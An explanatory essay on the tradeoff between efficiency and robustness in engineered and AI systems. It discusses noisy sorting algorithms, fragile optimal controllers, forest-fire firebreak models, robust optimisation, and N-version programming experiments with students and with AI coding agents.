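# The tradeoff between efficiency and flexibility, diversity and robustness in designing AI systems

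## What efficiency, flexibility, diversity and robustness mean, and why they compete

Engineers usually build a computing system for one main job, and they try to do that job with as little time, equipment and money as they can. Much of what they cut is unnecessary in normal operation, such as a second sensor, a check on an answer that is nearly always right, or a slower alternative method, but some of it would have helped when something went wrong. Computer scientists, economists and ecologists have each studied this tradeoff, usually as one between efficiency and robustness or resilience.

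This tradeoff takes several forms in AI systems. Developers shrink neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training) so that they run on cheaper hardware. They train models intensively to improve a single score. Many companies build products on the same few models. Each choice improves efficiency in some way, but may remove a margin or an alternative that would have helped when conditions changed. The basic mechanism is easier to see in a much smaller system.

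### Sorting cards with a faulty comparison

In *Beyond Efficiency*, David Ackley (2013) studied sorting a list by comparing pairs of items, a task that computer science regards as solved. He ran three standard sorting methods on 1,000 shuffled decks of 52 cards. Each method passed pairs of cards to a component that reported which card came first. The component gave a random answer on 10% of comparisons. Half of those answers would be right by chance, so about 5% of all comparisons were wrong.

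Ackley scored each result by adding up every card's distance from its proper position, from 0 for a perfectly sorted deck to 1,352 for a reversed one. The two efficient methods, quick sort and merge sort, did far worse than bubble sort, which is known for being slow. Kyle Beechly (2024) repeated the test in *tensort*, a library of sorting programs, and got average errors of 202 for quick sort, 201 for merge sort and 4 for bubble sort.

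Quick sort picks one card as a pivot, compares every other card with it once, and puts the lower cards in one pile and the higher cards in another. It then sorts each pile the same way. Suppose the cards are numbered 1 to 52, the pivot is card 26, and one wrong answer sends card 3 to the high pile. Quick sort then never compares card 3 with the cards in the low pile. If every later answer is right, card 3 ends up just after card 26, 23 places from where it belongs, and the 23 cards that should come after it are each one place too early, so one wrong answer puts the cards a total of 46 places out of position.

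Merge sort builds small sorted piles and combines them by repeatedly comparing the two front cards and taking the lower. Suppose a faulty comparison puts card 40 ahead of card 2. In the next merge, when card 40 reaches the front of its pile, all the cards below 40 in the other pile go out first. Card 2 and its neighbours come out late, behind card 40, so the error also misplaces cards that were not part of the faulty comparison.

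Bubble sort goes through the deck comparing each card with its neighbour, swaps the two if they are out of order, and then starts again from the beginning. In a nearly sorted deck, a wrong comparison puts two neighbours in the wrong order, a 2-point error that the next pass will probably correct. But a full run of 51 passes over 51 neighbouring pairs takes 2,601 comparisons, while merge sort needs at most 249.

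Repeated checks and small steps both help protect bubble sort from faulty comparisons. *Sorting by Swaps with Noisy Comparisons* (Gavenčiak, Geissmann and Lengler, 2018) isolates the effect of step size by studying a process that compares random pairs of items within a set distance of each other, with a fixed chance of error in each comparison. Allowing swaps over longer distances made the process settle faster but left the items in worse order.

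A slower algorithm is not necessarily more robust. In *Which sorting algorithm is most robust to noisy comparisons?* (2025), the blogger anirudhajith tested eight methods on lists of 100 numbers. Bubble sort again beat merge sort and quick sort, but selection sort and insertion sort, whose running time grows as steeply as bubble sort's, came last. Both use their extra comparisons poorly. Selection sort searches the whole remaining list for the lowest item and moves it into place without checking it again, so it can't correct a wrong comparison late in the search. Shellsort ranked second, one place above bubble sort, although it usually needs far fewer comparisons.

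Ackley found that the fast methods, quick sort and merge sort, became competitive with bubble sort if they made each comparison six times and took the most common answer. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of six is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Six times 249 is 1,494 comparisons, which is still fewer than a full bubble sort makes, so bubble sort may not be an efficient way to protect against this particular fault.

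Ackley distrusted the repair because it depends on independent errors, and real faults often come in bursts. So he added a second fault that made the component repeat its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, while quick sort's went above 550 and merge sort's above 650. Even with six repeats per comparison, quick sort and merge sort both stayed above 250.

### The terms, and the frontier

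Efficiency is performance on the expected task relative to the computation, data, parts or time used. Robustness is how well a system performs under faults, attacks or conditions that its design did not assume. A claim of robustness needs to specify the faults it covers, since bubble sort's average error was 4 under one fault but nearly 90 under two.

Flexibility is the ability to change behaviour, or to learn something new, when the task or the world changes. None of the three sorting methods can do this. Ackley proposed programs that would adapt by shifting effort between speed and checking according to the workload and the quality of the components.

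Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job. Diversity means differences between components, and it protects a system only if the components respond differently to whatever causes the failure. Engineers call it common-mode failure when several components fail on the same input, for a shared reason or more often than chance predicts. The sticky comparator is a small example, because its six answers share errors and so are much less useful than six independent ones.

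Beechly tried to build diversity into a sorting program, using the same principle as voting among redundant programs. His Robustsort sorts items in groups of three. It sorts each group with both bubble sort and rotation sort, which are constructed differently. If the results agree, it accepts them, and if not, it uses a third method. In 1,000 trials with a faulty comparator, bubble sort sometimes returned the order 3, 1, 2, which rotation sort never did. Both sometimes returned 1, 3, 2, so the second method gives less protection against that error.

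Beechly's measurements on lists of 2,048 items also show where efficiency and robustness really compete. The table shows results for eight of his ten methods when the component answers 10% of comparisons at random.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Average error | Listed method that beats it on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sort | 0.0022 | 269,252 | none |
| Merge sort | 0.0027 | 319,199 | quick sort |
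| Robustsort | 0.0369 | 21,177 | none |
| Magic Robustsort (stricter checks) | 0.0467 | 3,255 | none |
| Tensort (bubble sort on short groups) | 0.0566 | 34,223 | both of the two above |
| Recursive Robustsort | 0.2296 | 15,254 | Magic Robustsort |
| Recursive Magic Robustsort | 0.2492 | 1,824 | none |
| Bubble sort | 67.2298 | 707 | none |

The methods marked "none" form the efficiency-robustness frontier, the set of designs that can't improve in one quality without getting worse in the other. Someone who uses Tensort on this task can gain both speed and accuracy by switching to Magic Robustsort, but someone who already uses Magic Robustsort has to give up some of one to get more of the other. So a designer who says that making a system more robust would sacrifice too much efficiency is implying that the system is already on the frontier, which isn't true of a badly designed system.

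The reduction in error for a given slowdown also varies along the frontier. Magic Robustsort takes about 21 times as long as quick sort and cuts the error by a factor of about 83. Bubble sort takes 270 times as long as Recursive Magic Robustsort and cuts the error by a factor of 2.6. These figures come from one hobbyist's benchmarks under one kind of fault, and the order changes under another. With the sticky fault added, on 52 cards, the average error was 292 for Recursive Magic Robustsort and 97 for bubble sort.

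### When spare capacity is worth its cost

Ackley complains that his profession rarely considers this tradeoff. Programmers learn to care only about correctness and efficiency, assuming that the hardware never errs. The harm from a crash usually falls on someone else, so nobody assesses the risk. He wants a formal account of the tradeoff and suggests starting with highly optimized tolerance, a theory of designed systems that explicitly represents the size of failures.

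Moshe Vardi (2021), in *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency, but Nature Favors Resilience*, extends the criticism of efficiency to economics. He defines efficiency as optimal adaptation to an existing environment, and resilience as the ability to adapt to large or sudden changes in it. Resilience in this sense covers parts of both robustness and flexibility. One of his examples is the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control program relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the program treated the aircraft as stalling and pushed it into a dive. Two aircraft crashed. Such cases show the harm that missing redundancy can cause, but Vardi chose them after the disasters, so they leave out the backups that went unused in systems where nothing went wrong.

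Bruce Schneier (2020), in *The Security Value of Inefficiency*, argues that markets will not supply enough redundancy, diversity or overcapacity, because investors strip out any asset that looks idle. He wants governments to enforce antitrust law and require particular inefficiencies, such as fire escapes and lifeboats. Once all firms must pay for a safety margin, they can compete to provide it cheaply. Sergey Babkin objected in a comment on the essay that ordinary inefficiency wastes the excess and leaves no reserve. Selection sort is an example, since its extra comparisons create no spare capacity, though Schneier asks only for the right kind of inefficiency.

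Another reader, Kurt Seifried, said that to a business owner, a million dollars of unused capacity is wasted money that could have been spent on growth. He also sketched the standard answer, which is to compare the cost of a spare with the expected loss it prevents. If a disruption would cost $11 million and has a 10% chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is $1.1 million a year. A spare that prevents this loss and costs $1 million a year saves $100,000 a year on average.

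Whether the spare looks worthwhile depends on the period measured. Take a firm that makes a million units a year at $20 each, or $21 with the spare. In nine years out of ten, the firm with the spare looks less efficient because its units cost 5% more than those of a rival without one. Over ten years with one disruption, however, the rival spends $211 million on ten million units, or $21.10 each, against $21.00 for the firm with the spare. A manager who is reviewed every year therefore has a good reason to reject the spare, even though it saves money over the decade.

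In general, a spare saves money when its yearly cost is less than p × q × L, where p is the yearly probability of the disruption, L is the loss, and q is the average share of the loss that the spare prevents. Seifried's margin is thin. If the probability is 9% instead of 10%, the spare costs more than it saves. If the spare works 95% of the time, it prevents $1.045 million in losses a year, slightly more than it costs. A second identical spare would cost another $1 million a year but help only in the 5% of disruptions in which the first fails. It would prevent about $52,000 in losses a year if the two fail independently, and nothing if it always fails when the first does.

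Average losses don't show whether a driver or a firm could survive a large one. Vardi points out that car insurers make a profit, so drivers as a group pay in more than they get back. Insurance can still make sense for a driver whom one uninsured accident would ruin. Likewise, a firm that could not survive an $11 million loss should pay more than $1.1 million a year to avoid it. A larger problem is that p and L are often guesses. Records of past failures help estimate them for familiar disruptions, but hardly at all for new ones.

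### A proposed optimum

The ecologist Robert Ulanowicz proposed a balance that needs no such estimates. His measure applies to networks of flows, such as energy passing between species in a food web. Efficiency, in his special sense, is how far knowing where a flow starts tells an observer where it ends. Redundancy is the uncertainty that remains, and it is high when flows have many alternative routes. Let a be efficiency divided by the sum of the two. Ulanowicz scores resilience as

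R = −a ln a

The score is zero when a = 0 (all redundancy) and when a = 1 (no redundancy). It is highest where its slope, −ln a − 1, is zero, which is at a = 1/e (e ≈ 2.718), or about 0.37. The best network on this measure therefore has somewhat more redundancy than efficiency.

Wei and Zhou (2026), in *On the existence of Ulanowicz's optimal structural resilience in complex networks*, asked whether a network can reach that point. A two-node network cannot, because each node has only one place to send its flow, so redundancy is zero and *a* is always 1. Wei and Zhou prove that with three or more nodes, at least one pattern of flows always achieves this. They start from a network in which every node sends equal flows to every other, where *a* is below 1/e (for three nodes, *a* is about 0.23), and gradually shift the flows towards a one-way ring, where *a* is 1. Since *a* changes continuously,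 it must pass through 1/e. In the large symmetric networks they worked out, one version of the optimum puts about 54% of the flow on the main ring and spreads the other 46% thinly over many back-up links.

That result shows what is mathematically possible when designers can open any link they like. A network with fixed links may have no such point. In the symmetric model, for example, a ring with links only between neighbours has none once it grows beyond four nodes. The analysis also leaves out running costs, capacity limits and the course of an actual disruption. The peak falls at 1/e (about 0.37) partly because Ulanowicz chose the function to fit ecosystems, which often show values near 1/e, on the assumption that natural selection had already found a good balance. The formula doesn't account for how likely a failure is or how much damage it would do, so it gives an engineer little reason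 to aim for 0.37.

### Learning from failures

If nobody can estimate the risks in advance, a designer can try to make the system better at handling them as they appear. Jin and Lee (2025) argue for this in the position paper *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, taking the word "antifragile" from Nassim Taleb. In their usage, a robust system keeps working under known or bounded disturbances, a resilient system returns to its earlier state after a shock, and an antifragile system comes out of a shock better prepared for the next one. They object to testing an AI model once, against a fixed set of attacks, before release, because new attacks keep appearing. They want repeated stress tests that continue after release, in simulated or small-scale settings where failures are recoverable.

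The policy that looks best in the developers' current model of the world may do worse in the real environment than the best possible policy would. Jin and Lee call this difference the "robustness gap". They define a system as antifragile if the average gap falls over time and fragile if it grows. This definition is usable but loose, because any program that learns steadily in an unchanging environment would meet it without ever having gained from a shock.

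Jin and Lee's claim that catastrophic surprises are inevitable is stronger than the theorem behind it. The theorem shows that someone can construct a mistaken model with disastrous results in any environment of at least three states and two steps, but not that every real model is mistaken in that way. This doesn't undermine their practical proposal, since developers plainly do miss things. Jin and Lee acknowledge that stress testing takes computing power and specialist skill, and that published weaknesses can help attackers. They want their approach to complement conventional safeguards, and they regard designing antifragile methods as an open problem where serious failures are too rare to give much feedback, or where attackers adapt faster than developers can update their models.

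## Optimal designs that fail when an assumption is slightly wrong

An optimal design is the best one for its designer's model, and the real system always differs a little from that model. Often a small difference reduces performance only slightly. In the 1970s, however, control engineers found that a small difference could make a system fail completely, even if the design was provably optimal for the model.

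### A controller with almost no margin

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and uses the measurement to choose the next command. A car's cruise control, for example, measures speed and opens the throttle when the car slows on a hill. A system is unstable if the controller's corrections make errors grow instead of shrink. A stability margin is how much some part of the real system can differ from the model before the system becomes unstable. One important kind, the gain margin, is the margin for the strength of the actuator, the motor or valve that carries out the commands.

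Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is a standard way to design an optimal controller. It assumes that the system responds in proportion to its state and commands (linear) and that random disturbances and sensor errors follow a bell curve (Gaussian). The controller minimises the sum of squared deviations and squared control effort (quadratic).

The optimal controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the system's state by running the model forward and correcting the estimate when sensor readings differ from the prediction. A regulator then calculates the command as if the estimate were exact. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that this shortcut is optimal if the model is correct but leads to "misplaced optimism about robustness".

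If sensors measure the whole state exactly, the controller needs no filter and has wide stability margins. The system remains stable if the actuator is stronger than the model assumes by any amount, or up to 50% weaker (Ian Postlethwaite, 2000, in an emailed reply, *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*). *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose entire abstract reads "There are none", showed that no such guarantee survives once the filter is added.

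Doyle proved this with a system of two variables, x₁ and x₂, of which only x₁ has a sensor:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

sensor reading = x₁ + v

Here u is the command, w is a random disturbance of strength σ, and v is sensor noise of strength 1. Without control, x₁ and x₂ grow without limit. The designer minimises the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q puts more weight on deviations relative to effort.

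The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimates, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates at a rate of d times the difference between the sensor reading and the estimate of x₁, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If q and σ are both 96, f and d are both 12.

Now suppose that the real actuator delivers m times the commanded force, while the filter still assumes that m is 1. Doyle showed that the system can be stable only if

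1 + (1 − m)df > 0

so m must be less than 1 + 1/(df). With df at 144, an actuator about 0.7% stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. Larger values of q and σ make the margin as small as one likes.

The equations without noise show why such a small error matters. At exactly the limiting strength, the system can come to rest away from its target, with x₁ and x₂ at −12.08 and 12.08 and their estimates at −12 and 13. The estimates add up to 1, so the controller commands −12. The actuator delivers −12.08, which cancels the growth in x₂. In the filter, the sensor reading differs from the estimate by only 0.08, but the correction this produces cancels the change the model predicts, so the estimates also stay fixed. The command depends on the small sum of two large estimates of opposite sign, so a small percentage error in the model has a large effect on the command.

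With a stronger actuator, the offset grows. If the actuator is 1% too strong, the offset doubles about every 39 units of time. Without any control, it would double in less than one unit. The growth is slow enough at first that a person watching the system might have time to intervene, but the controller would not recover by itself.

The table applies Doyle's equations to three choices of q and σ. The last column uses the same regulator with exact measurements of both variables. That system is stable whenever fm is greater than 2, so increasing the actuator strength never makes it unstable.

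| q and σ | f and d | Increase tolerated with filter | Decrease tolerated with filter | Decrease tolerated with exact measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 4 | 6.25% | 7.6% | 50% |
| 96 | 12 | 0.69% | 6.3% | 83% |
| 9,996 | 102 | 0.0096% | 0.95% | 98% |

The controller with exact measurements is also optimal, and it is very robust, so optimisation alone doesn't explain the fragility. The fragility comes from combining the regulator with a filter that relies on a precise model of the actuator. Doyle concluded that the LQG method doesn't guarantee robustness in general, not that every LQG controller is fragile, so engineers have to check the margins of each design.

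### What robust control gives up

Doyle suggested making the filter less than optimal by designing it for fictitious noise. In his example, the designer can pretend that a very strong disturbance enters only at x₂, where the actuator acts. The filter then relies more on the sensor and less on the model, and the margins approach those of the controller with exact measurements. But more sensor noise gets into the commands. Engineers developed this idea into a method called loop transfer recovery.

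Other methods include the uncertainty in the design problem. H-infinity control minimises the largest amplification of any disturbance instead of the average cost. Mu analysis calculates how large a specified set of model errors can get before the system becomes unstable. All these methods give up some nominal performance (performance when the model is exactly right), because no controller has a lower average cost on the model than the LQG controller.

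*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) found that the same problem can arise when a computer learns a controller by trial and error. The paper used a version of Doyle's system that updates its command every tenth of a second, with the deviation weight and the disturbance strength both set to 1,000. The optimal controller for this system fails if the actuator is 0.07% too strong. The learning program started from 30,000 random controllers and improved each one in 100 steps, without using the formula for the optimum. The best controller it found performed 8.3% worse than the optimal one and failed if the actuator was 1.1% too strong. A controller trained in simulation could therefore fail on a real robot, and one trained on a single robot could fail on others of the same model because of small manufacturing differences.

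Venkataraman and Seiler then multiplied the commands during training by a random factor, so that the program optimised for a range of actuators. The factor varied between 0.9 and 1.1 at first and eventually between 0.6 and 1.4, and they repeated the training 20 times at each level. As the range widened, the margins generally improved and performance on the original model got worse.

In Doyle's example, stronger random disturbances instead reduce the optimal controller's margins. A disturbance pushes the system from outside, whereas an actuator error changes how the system responds to the controller's commands. Variation during training protects against the kind of error that the variation represents, but it may make the controller more vulnerable to another kind.

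### Firebreaks placed for the expected sparks

Doyle later worked with the physicist Jean Carlson on highly optimized tolerance, the theory that Ackley recommended as a starting point for computer scientists. In *Highly optimized tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle (1999) studied systems that engineers or natural selection have adapted to perform well despite known hazards. Their best-known example is a forest.

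A shorter paper, *Highly Optimized Tolerance: Robustness and Power Laws in Complex Systems*, places trees on a 32 by 32 grid. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits an empty square, nothing burns. If it hits a tree, the fire destroys that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

Planting more trees at random helps only up to a critical density. Beyond that, most trees form one connected cluster, and a single spark can destroy nearly all of it. A planner who knows where sparks are likely can do much better. One of Carlson and Doyle's methods added trees one at a time, each in the square that gave the highest expected yield. This produced yields above 0.9, with compact patches of trees separated by lines of empty squares. The patches were larger where sparks were rarer, because firebreaks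 take up space that could hold trees.

Suppose that a forest's firebreaks are planned on the assumption that sparks are eight times as common in the western half as in the eastern half. For a fixed total length of firebreak, the average loss is lowest if the eastern patches are four times as large as the western ones, for example if each eastern patch covers 2% of the forest and each western patch 0.5%. The same length of firebreak could instead divide the whole forest into equal patches of about 0.89%.

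| Where sparks fall | Average loss, optimised patches | Average loss, equal patches |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly in the west, as expected | 0.67% | 0.89% |
| Evenly | 1.25% | 0.89% |
| Mostly in the east | 1.83% | 0.89% |

The optimised forest does better than one with equal patches only if the forecast is roughly right. Designing for a more extreme forecast increases both the gain if it is right and the loss if it is wrong. For example, if sparks are forecast to be 1,000 times as common in the west, the best design makes the eastern patches 100 times as large as the western ones. Its average loss is a third of the loss with equal patches if the forecast is correct, but about 15 times that loss if sparks fall evenly.

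The design can also fail because of flaws in the firebreaks, since a tree growing in one lets the fire through to the next patch. In the first example, one gap between two eastern patches would only increase the loss from a fire there from 2% of the forest to 4%, but a planting error that left a gap in every firebreak would let one spark destroy the whole forest. Carlson and Doyle note that small changes hardly matter in a randomly planted forest. That stability is worth little, though, because large fires are already common there.

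Carlson and Doyle describe their forest-fire model as "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". The planner knows the probability of a spark at every point, expects a single spark and perfect firebreaks, and cares only about the average yield. The optimal design's fragility depends on these assumptions. For example, if the planner expects sparks to fall evenly, the best design has equal patches, and its average loss stays the same wherever the sparks fall. Carlson and Doyle add that a designer can accept a lower yield to allow for flaws in the firebreaks or several sparks, or can plant fewer trees than the maximum yield requires.

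### Accepting a lower yield to avoid disaster

Even with a correct forecast and perfect firebreaks, maximising the average yield leaves a few very large patches, and a spark occasionally lands in one. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) compare this with the classic gambling problem, in which maximising the total return leads to certain ruin.

They changed what the planner maximises. If a fire destroys a share s of the forest, the result scores

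(1 − s)^α / α

With α = 1, the score is the share of the forest left standing, as in the original model. Lower values of α penalise large losses more heavily. With α = −3, losing 90% of the forest lowers the score about 143 times as much as losing half of it.

On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 in the original design to 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. Large fires became much rarer, and a total loss became impossible. That seems worth giving up less than 2% of the yield, although Newman and colleagues warn that the yield could fall more in other models or where firebreaks are more expensive.

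They conjectured that their design would also cope better with gaps and unexpected sparks, because its largest patches are smaller. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

The evidence that real systems work like the model is weaker. Carlson and Doyle emphasised that fire sizes in their model forests follow a power law, in which very large fires are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Newman and colleagues calculated that in the two-dimensional model, fires above a given size become 1,000 times rarer when that size is multiplied by 100. In the records of real forest fires that they cite, they become only 10 times rarer. *Re-inventing Willis* also objects that Carlson and Doyle obtained their power law by assuming other power laws. One of these assumptions may be harmless, since the length of firebreak around a patch naturally rises with the square root of its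 area. Still, a power law in a system's failures is poor evidence that optimisation caused them.

### Choosing how much protection to buy

A designer who accepts lower performance for safety still has to decide how much to give up. *The Price of Robustness*, by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004), gives a method for controlling how much performance is lost by protecting a plan against uncertain data. Earlier methods could protect against every uncertain quantity taking its worst value at once, which is safe but often sacrifices a lot of performance. Bertsimas and Sim let the designer choose a number, Γ (gamma), and protect the plan against any Γ of those quantities taking their worst values together.

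Suppose that a plan has a limited capacity b. Let xᵢ be the amount of activity i in the plan, aᵢ the capacity that each unit of it is expected to use, and âᵢ the most by which the real use can exceed this. For whole-number values of Γ, the plan must satisfy

Σ aᵢxᵢ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of âᵢ|xᵢ|) ≤ b

With Γ at zero, this is the ordinary problem with no protection. With Γ equal to n, the number of uncertain quantities, it protects against the worst case for all of them. If the quantities vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, the probability of exceeding capacity is at most

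e^(−Γ²/2n)

For example, suppose a data centre has 4,000 units of capacity and runs identical jobs, each expected to use 20 units but able to use anywhere from 18 to 22. With no protection, the operator could schedule 200 jobs, but they would exceed capacity about half the time. Full protection allows only 181 jobs, a loss of 9.5%. With Γ = 50, the operator can schedule 195 jobs, a loss of 2.5%, and the probability of exceeding capacity is at most 0.16%. Raising Γ trades efficiency for robustness, and in this example giving up the first five jobs provides most of the protection.

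Protection sacrifices little efficiency here because some jobs use more than expected while others use less, so many of the errors cancel. They cancel less reliably when there are few uncertain quantities. If there are nine or fewer, the formula guarantees a risk below 1% only with full protection.

The guarantee also depends on the jobs varying independently. If they all ran the same software and their use rose and fell together, with every value from 18 to 22 units equally likely, the plan for 195 jobs would exceed capacity about 37% of the time.

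## Redundant programs that fail on the same inputs

Like the data-centre plan, redundant software relies on independent failures. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The computer runs every version on every input and uses the majority answer. The hope is that separate teams make different mistakes, so the correct versions outvote the wrong one.

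### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose that each of three versions fails on a share p of inputs, and that they fail independently. The vote fails if at least two versions fail. All three fail with probability p³, and exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any one of the three could be the version that is right. The total is

3p² − 2p³

If p is 1%, the vote fails on about 0.03% of inputs, which is about 34 times less often than a single version.

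Now suppose that a tenth of each version's failures come from a mistake that all three share. They all fail together on 0.1% of inputs, and each fails independently on another 0.9%. The independent failures make the vote wrong on only about 0.02% of inputs, but the shared mistake brings the total to about 0.12%, so voting reduces failures about 8-fold instead of 34-fold. Adding versions hardly helps. A vote among five versions with the shared mistake would still fail on just over 0.1% of inputs, compared with about 0.001% for five independent versions.

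### The 1986 experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They spent about 48 hours on average. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of its 241 yes-or-no results wrong.

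Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code (*Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The students' training at one university doesn't explain this, because each of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined affected programs from both universities.

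Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but a computer's rounding can make them give different answers in borderline cases.

Voting still helped. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about four years later, Knight and Leveson gave average failure rates of 0.07% for single versions and 0.004% for groups of three, roughly an 18-fold gain. If the same programs had failed independently, the gain would have been more than 600-fold.

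The critics, Avizienis and several of his former students, blamed the dependent failures on the student programmers' casual methods and light testing. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, at least where the critics had published failure rates. They added that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs had also found dependent failures.

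Later work gives the critics some support. Peter Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes a flight-control experiment in which stricter development rules and much more testing left fewer shared faults. After the second round of acceptance tests, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults, so a vote among them had very little left to correct.

Bishop also suspected that the interceptor task exaggerates the dependence between versions. Many of its results are true if any one of several conditions is true, so a mistake in one condition has no effect unless all the others are false. This happens on the same inputs in every version, so unrelated mistakes in different versions tend to show up together. He estimated that this could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently.

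### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

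(average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

The table applies this model to five cases. In each, a single version fails on 1% of inputs on average, but the cases differ in how many hard inputs the failures are concentrated on.

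| Share of inputs that are hard | Share of versions that fail on each hard input | Failure rate of three versions | Failure rate of five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.28% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.52% | 0.29% |
| 2% | 50% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 1.12% | 1.18% |

If most programmers would get an input wrong, a majority vote among their programs is more likely to fail on that input than a single program is, and adding versions makes failure more likely still. Eckhardt and Lee thought such cases unlikely. In their milder example, which uses invented figures, a single version fails on one in 5,000 inputs. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model, it takes 17.

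*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different development methods. If each method makes different inputs hard, joint failures become rarer, and can be even rarer than if the programs failed independently. Bishop found pairs of faults that never caused failures on the same input in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. One program's fault could only produce a wrong 1, and the other's could only produce a wrong 0.

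### The same task given to AI coding agents

A coding agent is a language model (a neural network that produces text, including program code) connected to software that lets it run and correct the code it writes. Agents make extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, using the original specification. They had each of 23 models, spread over five agent systems, write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the rest, 12 produced no program, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers.

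On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 versions failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 joint failures would be expected if the versions failed independently. This ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence because one version failed on 10,469 inputs, far more than any other, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the expected 115. Among the other 47 versions, only about 30 joint failures would be expected under independence, but at least 419 occurred.

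The table sets the two experiments side by side. The fifth row assumes that versions fail independently at their observed rates.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs, single version | 702 | 387.44 |
| Average failures per million inputs, group of three | about 40 | 130.99 |
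| The same, if failures were independent | about 1.1 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students', but groups of three agent programs failed about three times as often as groups of three student programs. Voting reduced average failures 18-fold for the students' programs in 1986 and threefold for the agents' in 2026, because so many of the agents' faulty programs failed on the same inputs. Shape of Code notes that human programmers in later experiments also had much lower error rates than the 1986 students, so the comparison doesn't show that agents write more reliable programs than people in general.

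Ron and colleagues emphasise that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three, or 68%, had no failures. Most of these, 10,296 groups, always had a correct majority because they contained at least two of the 27 single versions, out of 48, that never failed. In 2,925 of them all three versions were always right, and in the other 7,371 two such versions outvoted a faulty one. The remaining 7,000 groups had at least two faulty versions, and voting removed every failure in only 1,548 of these, or 22%.

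No group can do better than the best single version, since 27 versions had no failures. But a designer can't tell before testing which versions won't fail. A version picked at random had a 56% chance of never failing, and a group of three picked at random had a 68% chance.

Voting mainly protected against choosing a very bad version. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. The worst version also accounts for most of the improvement in the averages. Without it, single versions failed about 173 times on average, not far above the 131 for groups of three.

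### Whether varied languages, agents and models help

Twenty-one of the agents' versions failed at least once, which makes 210 pairs of faulty versions. In 121 of these pairs (58%), both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The share was 63% for pairs in the same programming language and 55% for pairs in different languages. It was 65% for pairs from the same agent system and 55% for pairs from different systems. Changing the language or the agent system reduced shared failures only slightly. Ron and colleagues did not measure the effect of changing the model alone.

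The choice of agent had a larger effect on whether a program had any faults. None of the 11 accepted programs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed. On this task, three programs from Codex would have been safer than programs from a mixture of agents, although nobody could have known that before the tests.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the correct answer is yes, but the faulty programs return no.

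Ron and colleagues' own analysis does not support their claim that most of the errors can be traced to weaknesses in the specification. The requirement about the circle is clear, and the programs got it wrong. The researchers found one real ambiguity, over how to measure an angle when the comparison allows for rounding, but it affected far fewer versions. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

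Specifications caused more trouble in an early experiment that Bishop reviews, accounting for 12 of the 104 faults found but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing removes many coding mistakes, but a tester who misreads an ambiguous requirement the same way the programmer did won't notice the error.

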